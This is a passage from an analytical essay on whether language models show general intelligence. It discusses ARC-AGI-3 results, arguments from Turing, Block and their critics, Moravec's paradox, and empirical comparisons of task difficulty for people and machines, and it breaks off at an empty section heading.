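### From half a percent to near the maximum

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best result of 0.37%. In April, a revision of the foundation's paper used a somewhat easier human standard and put the best result at 0.50%. Results on the foundation's standard set-up then rose quickly.

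| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

After the GPT-5.6 result, the newsletter writer Alberto extended the chart's trend line in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and concluded that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. Astra reached it in September, but with a different set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing its context, the text and reasoning available to it as it plays.

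The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. On the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July OpenAI had complained that the standard set-up discarded this reasoning, and reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its own settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the settings tripled the score, which implies a starting point above the official 7.8%, so 38.3% and 7.8% may not be directly comparable.

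Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out software made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that are available to every customer. The foundation had good reason to exclude custom software. Researchers at Duke University built a set of aids around a few of the public games. With these aids, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the skill that the researchers had supplied did not transfer.

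The 99.9% is harder to dismiss, since a human player also remembers what she was just thinking. But the 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the other scores in the table. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the change of set-up.

With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as seeing a large improvement in the ability to learn unfamiliar environments efficiently. ARC Prize still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial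 general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Astra was far less efficient with money. The standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, though his paper mentions energy and computation as other kinds of efficiency one might measure.

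### What the rise does to the view

Supporters of this view used to claim that language models are also poor at learning anything they have not practised. The rise in scores bears on that factual claim, though it cannot refute the definition of intelligence itself. In April 2026 the foundation still wrote that the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains", and scores below 1% seemed to confirm this. Anyone who took those scores as evidence against machine intelligence should count the September scores as evidence for it, unless something else explains the rise.

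Chollet's own argument suggests that Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 could have come from training on similar games. The games are verifiable tasks, because a program can tell when a player has won, and once the format was public, developers could have built thousands like them to train on. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public and has not explained the gain. It also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did.

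The Witness result also makes low move counts harder to interpret. A player who needs few moves may be learning very fast, or may have recognised the type of game and have little to learn. These two players would get very different scores under Chollet's formula but the same score on ARC-AGI-3.

Still, practice on similar games would not guarantee success on the private ones, because the foundation designed them to differ from the public games. Astra's notes are some evidence that it learned during play. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan its moves. These observations are more likely if Astra can learn unfamiliar games than if it only recognises familiar ones. The size of that difference depends on what Astra trained on, which outsiders do not know.

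To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to test a model on a kind of task its developers could not have anticipated, and compare its progress with that of people equally new to it. The task would also need to be less clearly defined than a video game. ARC Prize says its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A model that can discover the goal of such a game in a few moves may still be slow to learn what a customer wants from a program, or what would improve the second half of a story.

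## The view that broad performance is evidence of intelligence

We judge whether a colleague is intelligent by what she says and the work she does, and we rarely ask how many hours of practice she needed. The third view holds that we should judge machines in the same way, and that language models now do well enough in enough fields to count as generally intelligent. Some critics deny only that performance can prove intelligence, while others deny that a machine's performance is even evidence of it.

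### Turing's argument from other people

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing replied that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, we would each be unsure whether anyone else thinks. Rather than keep arguing about this, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected that most people who shared Jefferson's doubts would accept conversation as a test for machines rather than doubt that other people think.

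Turing also considered the suspicion that a machine might recite a poem it did not understand. In his imagined oral examination, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the machine's sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that only played a recording of a sonnet could not answer such questions.

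Only passing the test is evidence about whether a machine thinks, because a machine might fail by thinking in a way very unlike ours. A person pretending to be a computer would similarly fail because of slow arithmetic. Turing offered his game as a replacement for the question whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but people who use his argument today usually want to answer the original question.

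Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would mistake the machine for the person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Johnson reports a study from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human.

A short conversation can be a weak test, however. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a program of about 200 lines that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords, so a remark about a father might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities, but Block saw no reason why a more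 complex program without intelligence could not fool almost any judge.

### A cascade of harder evidence

Chen and colleagues therefore ask for more than conversation. They judge intelligence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous about their article in *Nature*, quotes their reasoning that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They say that no single test decides the matter, "but evidence accumulates".

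They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires both breadth, meaning ability in several domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains.

Johnson sets out the three levels of evidence that the four scholars consider. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. In February 2026 they held that the leading models had reached the first two. They do not require the third, since very few people would meet it.

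The olympiad results support the claim of depth. A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write proofs for unfamiliar problems. Chen and colleagues point out that readers have preferred some machine-written literary texts to texts by human experts. These two kinds of evidence partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because a lenient reader cannot make a wrong proof correct, and developers have no automatic check that a model could use to practise writing stories.

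Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an earlier version of this argument in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early and still incomplete form of general intelligence. Chen and colleagues make the claim without that qualification.

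They also argue against several supposed requirements for intelligence. In their view, a system does not need to set its own goals, because an oracle that only answered questions would be intelligent if it answered them correctly. It does not need a body that it can move, because the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It also does not need to be free of errors, since people have false memories and cognitive biases.

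Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, argues that if general intelligence means doing almost everything a human mind can do, then it seems to include controlling a body, and that Chen and colleagues cannot call this requirement a human prejudice after using human abilities to define the term. They could answer by limiting the definition to abilities that show in text. That definition would still cover a great deal, including code and fiction, but the conclusion would be less dramatic than "human-level intelligence" suggests.

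Another complaint is that comparing models with people makes the models look more intelligent than they are. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one reader points out that a model has far more data, memory and energy than any person. He likens the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy works well against a machine that is merely fast or accurate at one thing, but less well against one that does many things, because a cannonball lacks a bird's other abilities, such as turning round or landing on a branch.

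### Why breadth carries the argument

Chen and colleagues concede that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations". They would have to say the same of the chess computer Deep Blue. No level of ability in one field is enough, so the argument must rely on the number and variety of fields.

Success in several different fields is stronger evidence of intelligence than success in one. Suppose a machine has one narrow skill and only a 1 in 10 chance of doing well in any other field. If its results in different fields are independent, the chance that it also does well in five others is 1 in 100,000. A machine with general intelligence would probably do well in all of them. Success in all six fields is therefore very strong evidence that the machine has more than one narrow skill. An engineer could build six narrow skills into one machine, but an interrogator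 who chooses the questions afterwards can ask about a seventh field. Turing saw this as an advantage of his method, which could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

The calculation doesn't work against a single method that succeeds in every field without intelligence, because the results would then share a cause. For a language model, the obvious such method is some way of reworking human text, which covers all these fields. Breadth is therefore much stronger evidence against a collection of unrelated tricks than against a single method of this kind.

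Some people also question how broad and deep the models' abilities are. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide legal cases more like students than like judges. He attributes this to their training on written opinions, which often leave out considerations that influenced the judge, such as views about economic policy. A reader replies that this is "a consequence of ignorance, not unintelligence". If Leiter's explanation is right, the reader has a point, because a brilliant newcomer who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake. Still, a model that lacks this knowledge does not yet do a judge's work at an expert level.

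We can test a few of a person's abilities and guess the rest, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect machines to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unfamiliar to us. A gold medal in mathematics would then be weaker evidence of practical reasoning in a machine than in a person. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* article, criticises the question itself because human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so current machines may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Broad performance can still be evidence of intelligence, but both points limit how far we can generalise from the fields tested.

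### A machine that looks everything up

Block gives the purest case of a single method that works everywhere without intelligence. He was arguing against a refined version of Turing's test, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Unlike the original, this version does not depend on how gullible the judges are or which questions they happen to think of.

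The argument described in Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* begins with the fact that only a finite number of sentences are possible in a conversation of limited length. In the thought experiment, programmers write out every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

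Such a lookup table could discuss Mr Pickwick, solve a chess problem and write a sonnet, but it would only match its input against a list. Block concludes that the table has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block thinks that processing can be intelligent without being like ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. But he holds that only some ways of producing good answers involve intelligence, and the lookup table is his example of one that does not.

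Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the table lacks intelligence but denies that its inner workings show this. Ben-Yami (2005), *Behaviorism and psychologism*, places the fault in its linguistic behaviour and compares the table to a suitor who recites romantic lines that someone else whispers to him. Both philosophers would presumably agree that the printed answers alone do not show who deserves credit for them.

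The table is an effective objection to the claim that performance proves intelligence. If a conceivable machine could give every right answer without intelligence, right answers do not guarantee intelligence. But whether right answers are evidence of intelligence depends on how likely we are to meet such a machine.

### The reply from size

We will never meet one, as the computer scientists Stuart Shieber, in 2007, and Scott Aaronson, in 2011, both argued from the size of the table. Take only the texts of 1,000 characters, which is a few paragraphs at most. With 30 symbols, enough for the letters, a space and three punctuation marks, the number of possible texts is

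$$30^{1000} \approx 10^{1477}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A table that stored one entry on each atom would run out of room after texts of 54 characters, about the length of a short sentence.

The table would be huge even if most of these texts were gibberish and a single reply ("I don't follow") covered all the gibberish. If grammar and sense left a writer an average of only two choices for each character, there would still be $2^{1000}$ sensible texts, or about $10^{301}$. An hour of conversation is much longer than 1,000 characters, so the real table would be larger still.

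Any machine we can build must therefore store something far shorter than the list of answers and compute its replies from that, so a full lookup table cannot explain what a real machine does. The machine could still store answers to a great many particular questions, such as popular programming exercises.

A system can also compress and compute without having general intelligence. A calculator that multiplies numbers of up to ten digits can handle $10^{20}$ pairs with a short procedure, storing none of the products, yet Chen and colleagues themselves deny it general intelligence. Defenders of their view must also assume that any procedure of feasible size that could handle open conversation and expert work in many fields would amount to general intelligence. Many people find this plausible, but nobody has proved it.

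Several critics in the discussion at Leiter Reports think language models use such a procedure. They think the models interpolate, filling gaps between examples but failing beyond them. One critic can easily imagine a model writing a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because it has examples of both, but he sees no reason to expect it to write an "Eleanor Rigby".

Another contributor answers that the distinction between interpolating and going beyond the examples does not hold for data with very many features. If each example has only two features, a new one will often lie between old ones. If it has thousands, almost every new example differs from all the old ones in some direction, so nearly everything a model does with new input counts as going beyond the examples. This weakens the claim that models can only interpolate, but does not show how far beyond their examples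 they can go.

### What it matters that engineers built the machine

In comments at Daily Nous in February 2026, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a different answer to the reply from size. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe but considers this irrelevant. In his view, the example shows that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, and how large such a system must be is an open question. He adds that language models prove such a system "need not be bigger than the visible universe".

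The last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny. Maudlin therefore needs a separate reason for thinking they are unintelligent, and he finds one in how they came about.

Maudlin says that in a grocer's shop we can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. But a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be in front of us. Similarly, we know that people have human brains and that large teams of engineers built language models. Maudlin considers this relevant evidence and denies that using it shows a bias in favour of humans. He would more readily infer intelligence from the same behaviour in a silicon-based alien, which would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

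He also remarks that we learn more from a person's answers if we know the person had no access to a phone. Suppose, for example, that an examiner starts with even odds that a student understands the subject, and the student then writes a good essay. The chances below are invented.

| Conditions | Chance of a good essay with understanding | Chance without understanding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding after the essay |
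|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phone | 90% | 2% | 45 | 98% |
| Phone allowed | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

The essay is the same in both rows, but it is much weaker evidence when the student could have copied it. A language model's training data corresponds to the student's phone, so Maudlin is right that identical output can be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. But a ratio of 1.5 is still above 1, so the essay is some evidence. Maudlin's argument shows that the inference needs more support for machines, but he doesn't say how much more.

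Testers can guard against recalled answers by asking questions whose answers are not in the training data. Olympiad problems are useful for this because the organisers choose new ones each year. In research, it is harder to be sure that an answer is new. A reader at Leiter Reports quotes a paper from early 2026 on machine-assisted answers to questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. According to the paper, people had announced several such solutions as new and then found them in older publications.

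When another reader asked whether sufficiently good results could ever persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone could not, and cited the lookup table again. The table supports him if he means that output can never prove intelligence, but not if he means that output can never make it probable, because no real machine is a lookup table.

### Is the known mechanism explanation enough?

*Nature* also published a reply that goes further than Maudlin's. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and compare only their outputs. He argues that the two cases differ. We derived the concept of intelligence from human beings, whose minds we do not fully understand, and we have no other explanation for their cognitive behaviour. Engineers designed language models, however, and know that they work by statistically optimising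 predictions about the next piece of text. He considers this enough to explain what the models do without supposing that they understand.

If the known mechanism predicted the models' performance just as well as general intelligence does, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the performance would be no evidence of intelligence. But the mechanism that Vannacci describes is mainly a training method. Knowing that method does not show us what a trained model does when it writes a proof, and nobody could have used it to work out which problems a model would solve. Leon Bergen, one of the four scholars, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing deliberately allowed for machines that work even though their makers cannot satisfactorily describe how.

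Researchers have begun to identify the procedures models use to predict text. The contributor at Leiter Reports who questioned the idea of interpolation mentions induction heads, small parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predict whatever followed it. This works for patterns of invented words as well as familiar ones. The procedure is simple and falls well short of general intelligence, but describing it is more informative than saying that the model predicts text.

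Vannacci allows that machines could in principle have general intelligence, but to establish it he would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This is a strange requirement for a computer, since its mechanism produces all its output. A complete account of how brain cells produce a mathematician's proof would not show that she lacked intelligence. He is right, though, that a language model's success has possible explanations that a person's does not, and this weakens the evidence for intelligence without removing it.

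### The conjuror objection

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the idea of weighing explanations here. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he first criticises the definition of intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", and that it is too broad because a simulation could satisfy it. Similarly, a miner who defined gold as a yellow metal could not use that definition to show that he had found gold rather than pyrite.

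Feser holds that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He sees skill at mathematics, language and science as a result of intelligence, not as what it consists in, much as water is clear and liquid because of its chemical nature.

These criticisms would be serious if Chen and colleagues were deducing intelligence from a definition, but they are weaker against an argument from evidence. Yellowness is some evidence of gold, although pyrite is yellow too, and people could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition. If skill at mathematics normally follows from intelligence, as Feser says, then the skill is a reason to suspect intelligence unless we already know of another cause.

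Feser argues that computers only simulate intelligence, however well they perform. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks can be convincing but are not real magic, because we know they rely on sleight of hand and other ordinary means. Computers, he argues, respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. A program that handles the word "love" skilfully can seem to grasp the concept of love because the word usually expresses that concept. In his view, more data or a better program would only make the simulation more convincing.

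If this is right, a machine's performance is no evidence of intelligence, just as a magician's improvement is no evidence of magic to someone who knows how the tricks work. Feser's prior odds that a machine is intelligent are zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

Feser's argument depends on the premise that a process which responds only to physical form can never amount to a grasp of meaning. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand is not magic, but whether computation can be thought is still in dispute. Brain cells also respond to physical signals, and one reader of Feser's blog asks how people learn meanings from nothing but other people's sounds and behaviour. Feser defends a wider theory of the human intellect in his book *Immortal Souls*, and a reader who accepts that theory may find the premise convincing. Another commenter on the blog asks whether there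 is any task that a machine without understanding could never do. Feser's article mentions occasional slips, where a word does not carry the concept it usually expresses, but it allows that developers might correct them, so even a machine that never slipped would not count against his argument.

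## Does difficulty for people predict difficulty for machines?

A machine that plays chess or writes programs impresses us partly because most people find these tasks difficult. If they were difficult for machines too, only a very capable machine would succeed at them. But if difficulty for people is a poor predictor of difficulty for machines, we need another way to tell which successes should surprise us.

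### Why chess and programming feel like hard work

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. A beginner following a line of chess moves, or tracing how a program changes its variables, has to keep track of more than that, one conscious step at a time. Much of this becomes automatic only after years of practice.

Herbert Simon, one of the AI pioneers who had praised chess in 1958, measured the effect of that practice with William Chase in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After five seconds they hid the board and asked the player to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse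 than the beginner had done on real positions.

Chase and Simon proposed that the master saw the board in chunks, familiar groups of four or five pieces that he could remember as single items, rather than simply having a better memory. Someone who can hold about five items in memory can then remember 20 pieces or more. In another test, the master recognised four of nine positions from published games but recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so he wasn't relying on memories of whole games. The experiment had only three players, and a later analysis of similar experiments found that strong players do keep some advantage on random boards.

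Masters also consider no more moves than weaker players, but they consider better ones. Chase and Simon thought that slow, conscious reasoning had turned into fast, unconscious perception, so a master could fairly claim to "see" the right move. How hard a position feels therefore depends partly on the player. A computer can hold millions of positions in memory without practice, so the memory limit that makes chess a strain for people hardly affects it.

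Seeing and walking feel easy because nearly all the work is unconscious. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". To pick up a cup, we have to separate it from the background, judge its distance, shape a hand to fit it and grip it firmly enough, but we notice almost none of this.

Anyone who ranks tasks by how much effort they take people will put chess far above picking up a cup. Early AI researchers did much the same. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later remarked that they had taken intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging". Once they had programs that could do logic and algebra, many wrongly expected vision and common sense to follow soon.

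### Moravec's paradox and the tasks nobody mentions

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection had made our ancestors extremely good at perceiving and moving. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people were still bad at it. On this account, chess seems difficult to us but is not very difficult in itself.

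Moravec compared a few particular skills, but the popular version of his paradox is that, across all tasks, what is hard for people tends to be easy for computers, and vice versa. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested this. He thinks it looks true only because of the tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. He sorts tasks into four groups and gives examples of each.

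| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; playing noughts and crosses | Playing football; folding clothes |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; playing chess | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

Programmers routinely solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and these tasks get little attention from researchers. Most researchers also avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they make no progress on them. Football interests them because it is easier for people than for machines, and people show that it can be done. They are also interested in web search, which machines do more easily, because it lets people do what they could not do alone.

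An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each of the four groups contains 100 tasks, so human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty. Researchers discuss 80 tasks from each of the two interesting groups, where tasks are hard for people and easy for machines or the reverse, and 5 from each of the others. Of the 85 discussed tasks that are hard for people, 80 (94%) are easy for machines, compared with 50% of all the tasks that are hard for people. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero over all 400 tasks and −0.88 over those discussed.

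Narayanan's argument shows that a list of striking examples can't establish the paradox. It doesn't show that the paradox is false, because nobody knows how many tasks each group contains. The examples are enough to support a weaker claim, that how hard a task is for people is not a reliable guide to how hard it is for machines. The comparison between chess and programming relies only on this weaker claim.

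### Is there anything in the evolutionary story?

Narayanan also doubts the explanation. Moravec admired programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs turned out to work only in narrow settings with fully specified rules. In other settings, reasoning needs common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves count as hard for machines. Narayanan suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities underneath it.

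He also points to vision, which people cited as a standard example of the paradox until neural networks quickly became much better at recognising objects around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind those networks by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but lacked suitable hardware. Someone who had concluded from evolution that machine vision was far off would have had no warning of this improvement.

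The best defence of the evolutionary account is Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Erdil accepts that a skill's age cannot be the whole explanation, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that natural selection will have refined a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the others are bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first condition.

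Erdil thinks the human genome is too small to store these skills. He estimates that describing the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, while the genome holds only a few hundred megabytes. Evolution can therefore only have designed the system that learns the skills, including the eyes and the ways of learning to use them. A machine with a worse design can compensate with more data than a person meets in a lifetime. So Erdil expects machines to master a task early if evolution did little to prepare us for it and examples are plentiful.

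He also explains why we misjudge difficulty. We call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than the average person. When natural selection has strongly favored a skill, nearly everyone is good at it, so it seems easy. This suggests that we can estimate how hard a task is for machines without guessing about prehistory, by comparing the best performers with the median among people with equal training. The wider the gap, the sooner we should expect a machine to do the task.

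In December 2024 Erdil predicted that machines would take over tasks such as software engineering, novel-writing, musical composition and the abstract parts of mathematics early, and that the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons would be harder to automate. Programming has gone as he expected so far, but the forecast was not very risky, since language models were already writing code and passable prose. His account also does not easily explain why machines took about two decades longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess, since both games are recent inventions by evolutionary standards and the best players of both are far better than the average one.

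### What researchers find when they measure it

Several groups have compared what is difficult for people and for models, but none drew its tasks from anything close to the full range of things people do. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) made the most informative comparison, in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave puzzles to 521 people in the United States and to three leading models. The main set had 100 puzzles, 20 in each of five families. All were simple enough for both people and models to solve reliably, so the researchers compared effort rather than failure. They measured people's effort by the time taken, and models' effort by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the reasoning written before answering.

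Within a family of puzzles, those that were harder for people were mostly harder for models too, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles pooled together, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles, where the solver must combine four numbers to make 24, took people the longest but required the least work from every model. Mazes required the most work from the models, but people solved them faster than average. The two results are compatible because a harder maze is harder for both people and models, even though mazes as a group are easy for people and laborious for models.

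By contrast, an earlier study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that models reasoned at greatest length on the kinds of problem that took people longest, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic was the easiest kind and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC were the hardest. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report the study's correlations between people's time and the length of models' reasoning as 0.57 within a kind of problem and 0.97 across seven kinds. When Hu and Wang repeated six of the seven tasks with two other models, the correlation across kinds was about 0.89.

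Arithmetic is at opposite ends of the scale of human difficulty in these two studies because they used different arithmetic tasks. De Varda's volunteers did ordinary sums, while Wang's had to search for a combination that works. With only five or seven kinds of task, the choice of a single task can change the sign of the correlation.

Critics have also questioned whether the length of a model's reasoning measures difficulty, since some models write a lot about 2 + 2. Hu and Wang answer that their models wrote more for the harder kind of sum in 47 of 48 comparisons. This suggests that length reflects something about the problem, but it doesn't suggest that a model is more likely to fail when it writes more.

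Studies that count errors find a weaker relationship.

- *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that take both images and text. Across six tasks the two groups tended to find the same ones difficult, but the agreement on individual questions within a task was small. Models were very good at vocabulary and very poor at mental rotation, the task of imagining an object turned round.
- *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 combinations of a language and a text task, such as judging how similar two sentences are.
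- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) looked at individual questions from standard tests, and on most of them human measures of difficulty had little or no relation to which questions models got wrong.
- *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studied models that mark children's short answers. Models did not reliably do worse on the questions where human markers disagreed with one another.

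These figures don't show the strong negative correlation that the popular paradox predicts. They support the ordinary assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for machines, but only within one kind of task.

AI models also fail more often at tasks that take skilled people longer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In the usual estimate from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

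Difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines well within software and within mathematics contests, but very poorly between domains. In early 2025, the horizons for operating a computer through its screen, with a mouse, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A model that could do programming tasks that take people 100 minutes could thus do only those tasks with a screen and mouse that take people one to two and a half minutes. The length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could do it. Models have improved greatly since then, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

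Writing a program that would take an expert a day is therefore harder for a model than writing one that would take the expert ten minutes. But we can't infer that it is harder for a machine than folding a shirt, or that a machine that could write the program could also fold the shirt.

### Hard in the worst case

Mathematicians can measure a problem's difficulty without reference to people, by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. For an input of size 80, growth like $n^3$ means 512,000 steps, while growth like $2^n$ means more than $10^{24}$.

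Applying this to chess requires imagining a board of $n$ by $n$ squares, with more pieces as the board grows, because the ordinary game has a fixed size. *Is Chess ripe for foundational exposition/research?*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, cites the result that this generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. Generalised chess is therefore provably hard, in the sense that no algorithm can tell who wins from every position in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$.

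The number of possible games does not explain why chess is hard. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician who works on games, illustrates this with nim. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Even a moderately large game of nim allows more moves than chess, but there is a simple way to win. A player writes the size of each heap in binary and leaves the opponent with an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, with two 1s in each of the outer columns and none in the middle. Any move the opponent makes will break this pattern, and the player can always restore it.

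Programming looks even harder for machines than chess, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what its specification requires. The argument goes back to a proof that Turing published in 1936. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program meets the specification "this program eventually stops". We could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

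Both results are about every possible case, so they are consistent with the fact that machines play excellent chess and write useful programs. A chess player only has to find a better move than the opponent does, on a board of 64 squares. A programmer has to write one program that works, not judge arbitrary programs, and can choose a form that is easy to check. People who call chess or programming "tractable" for machines must therefore mean that some feasible method does well on the cases people care about, not that the task is easy in the worst case. Complexity theory doesn't tell us where such methods exist, and the limits it does establish apply to grandmasters and human programmers as much as to machines.

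### Can the machine practise?

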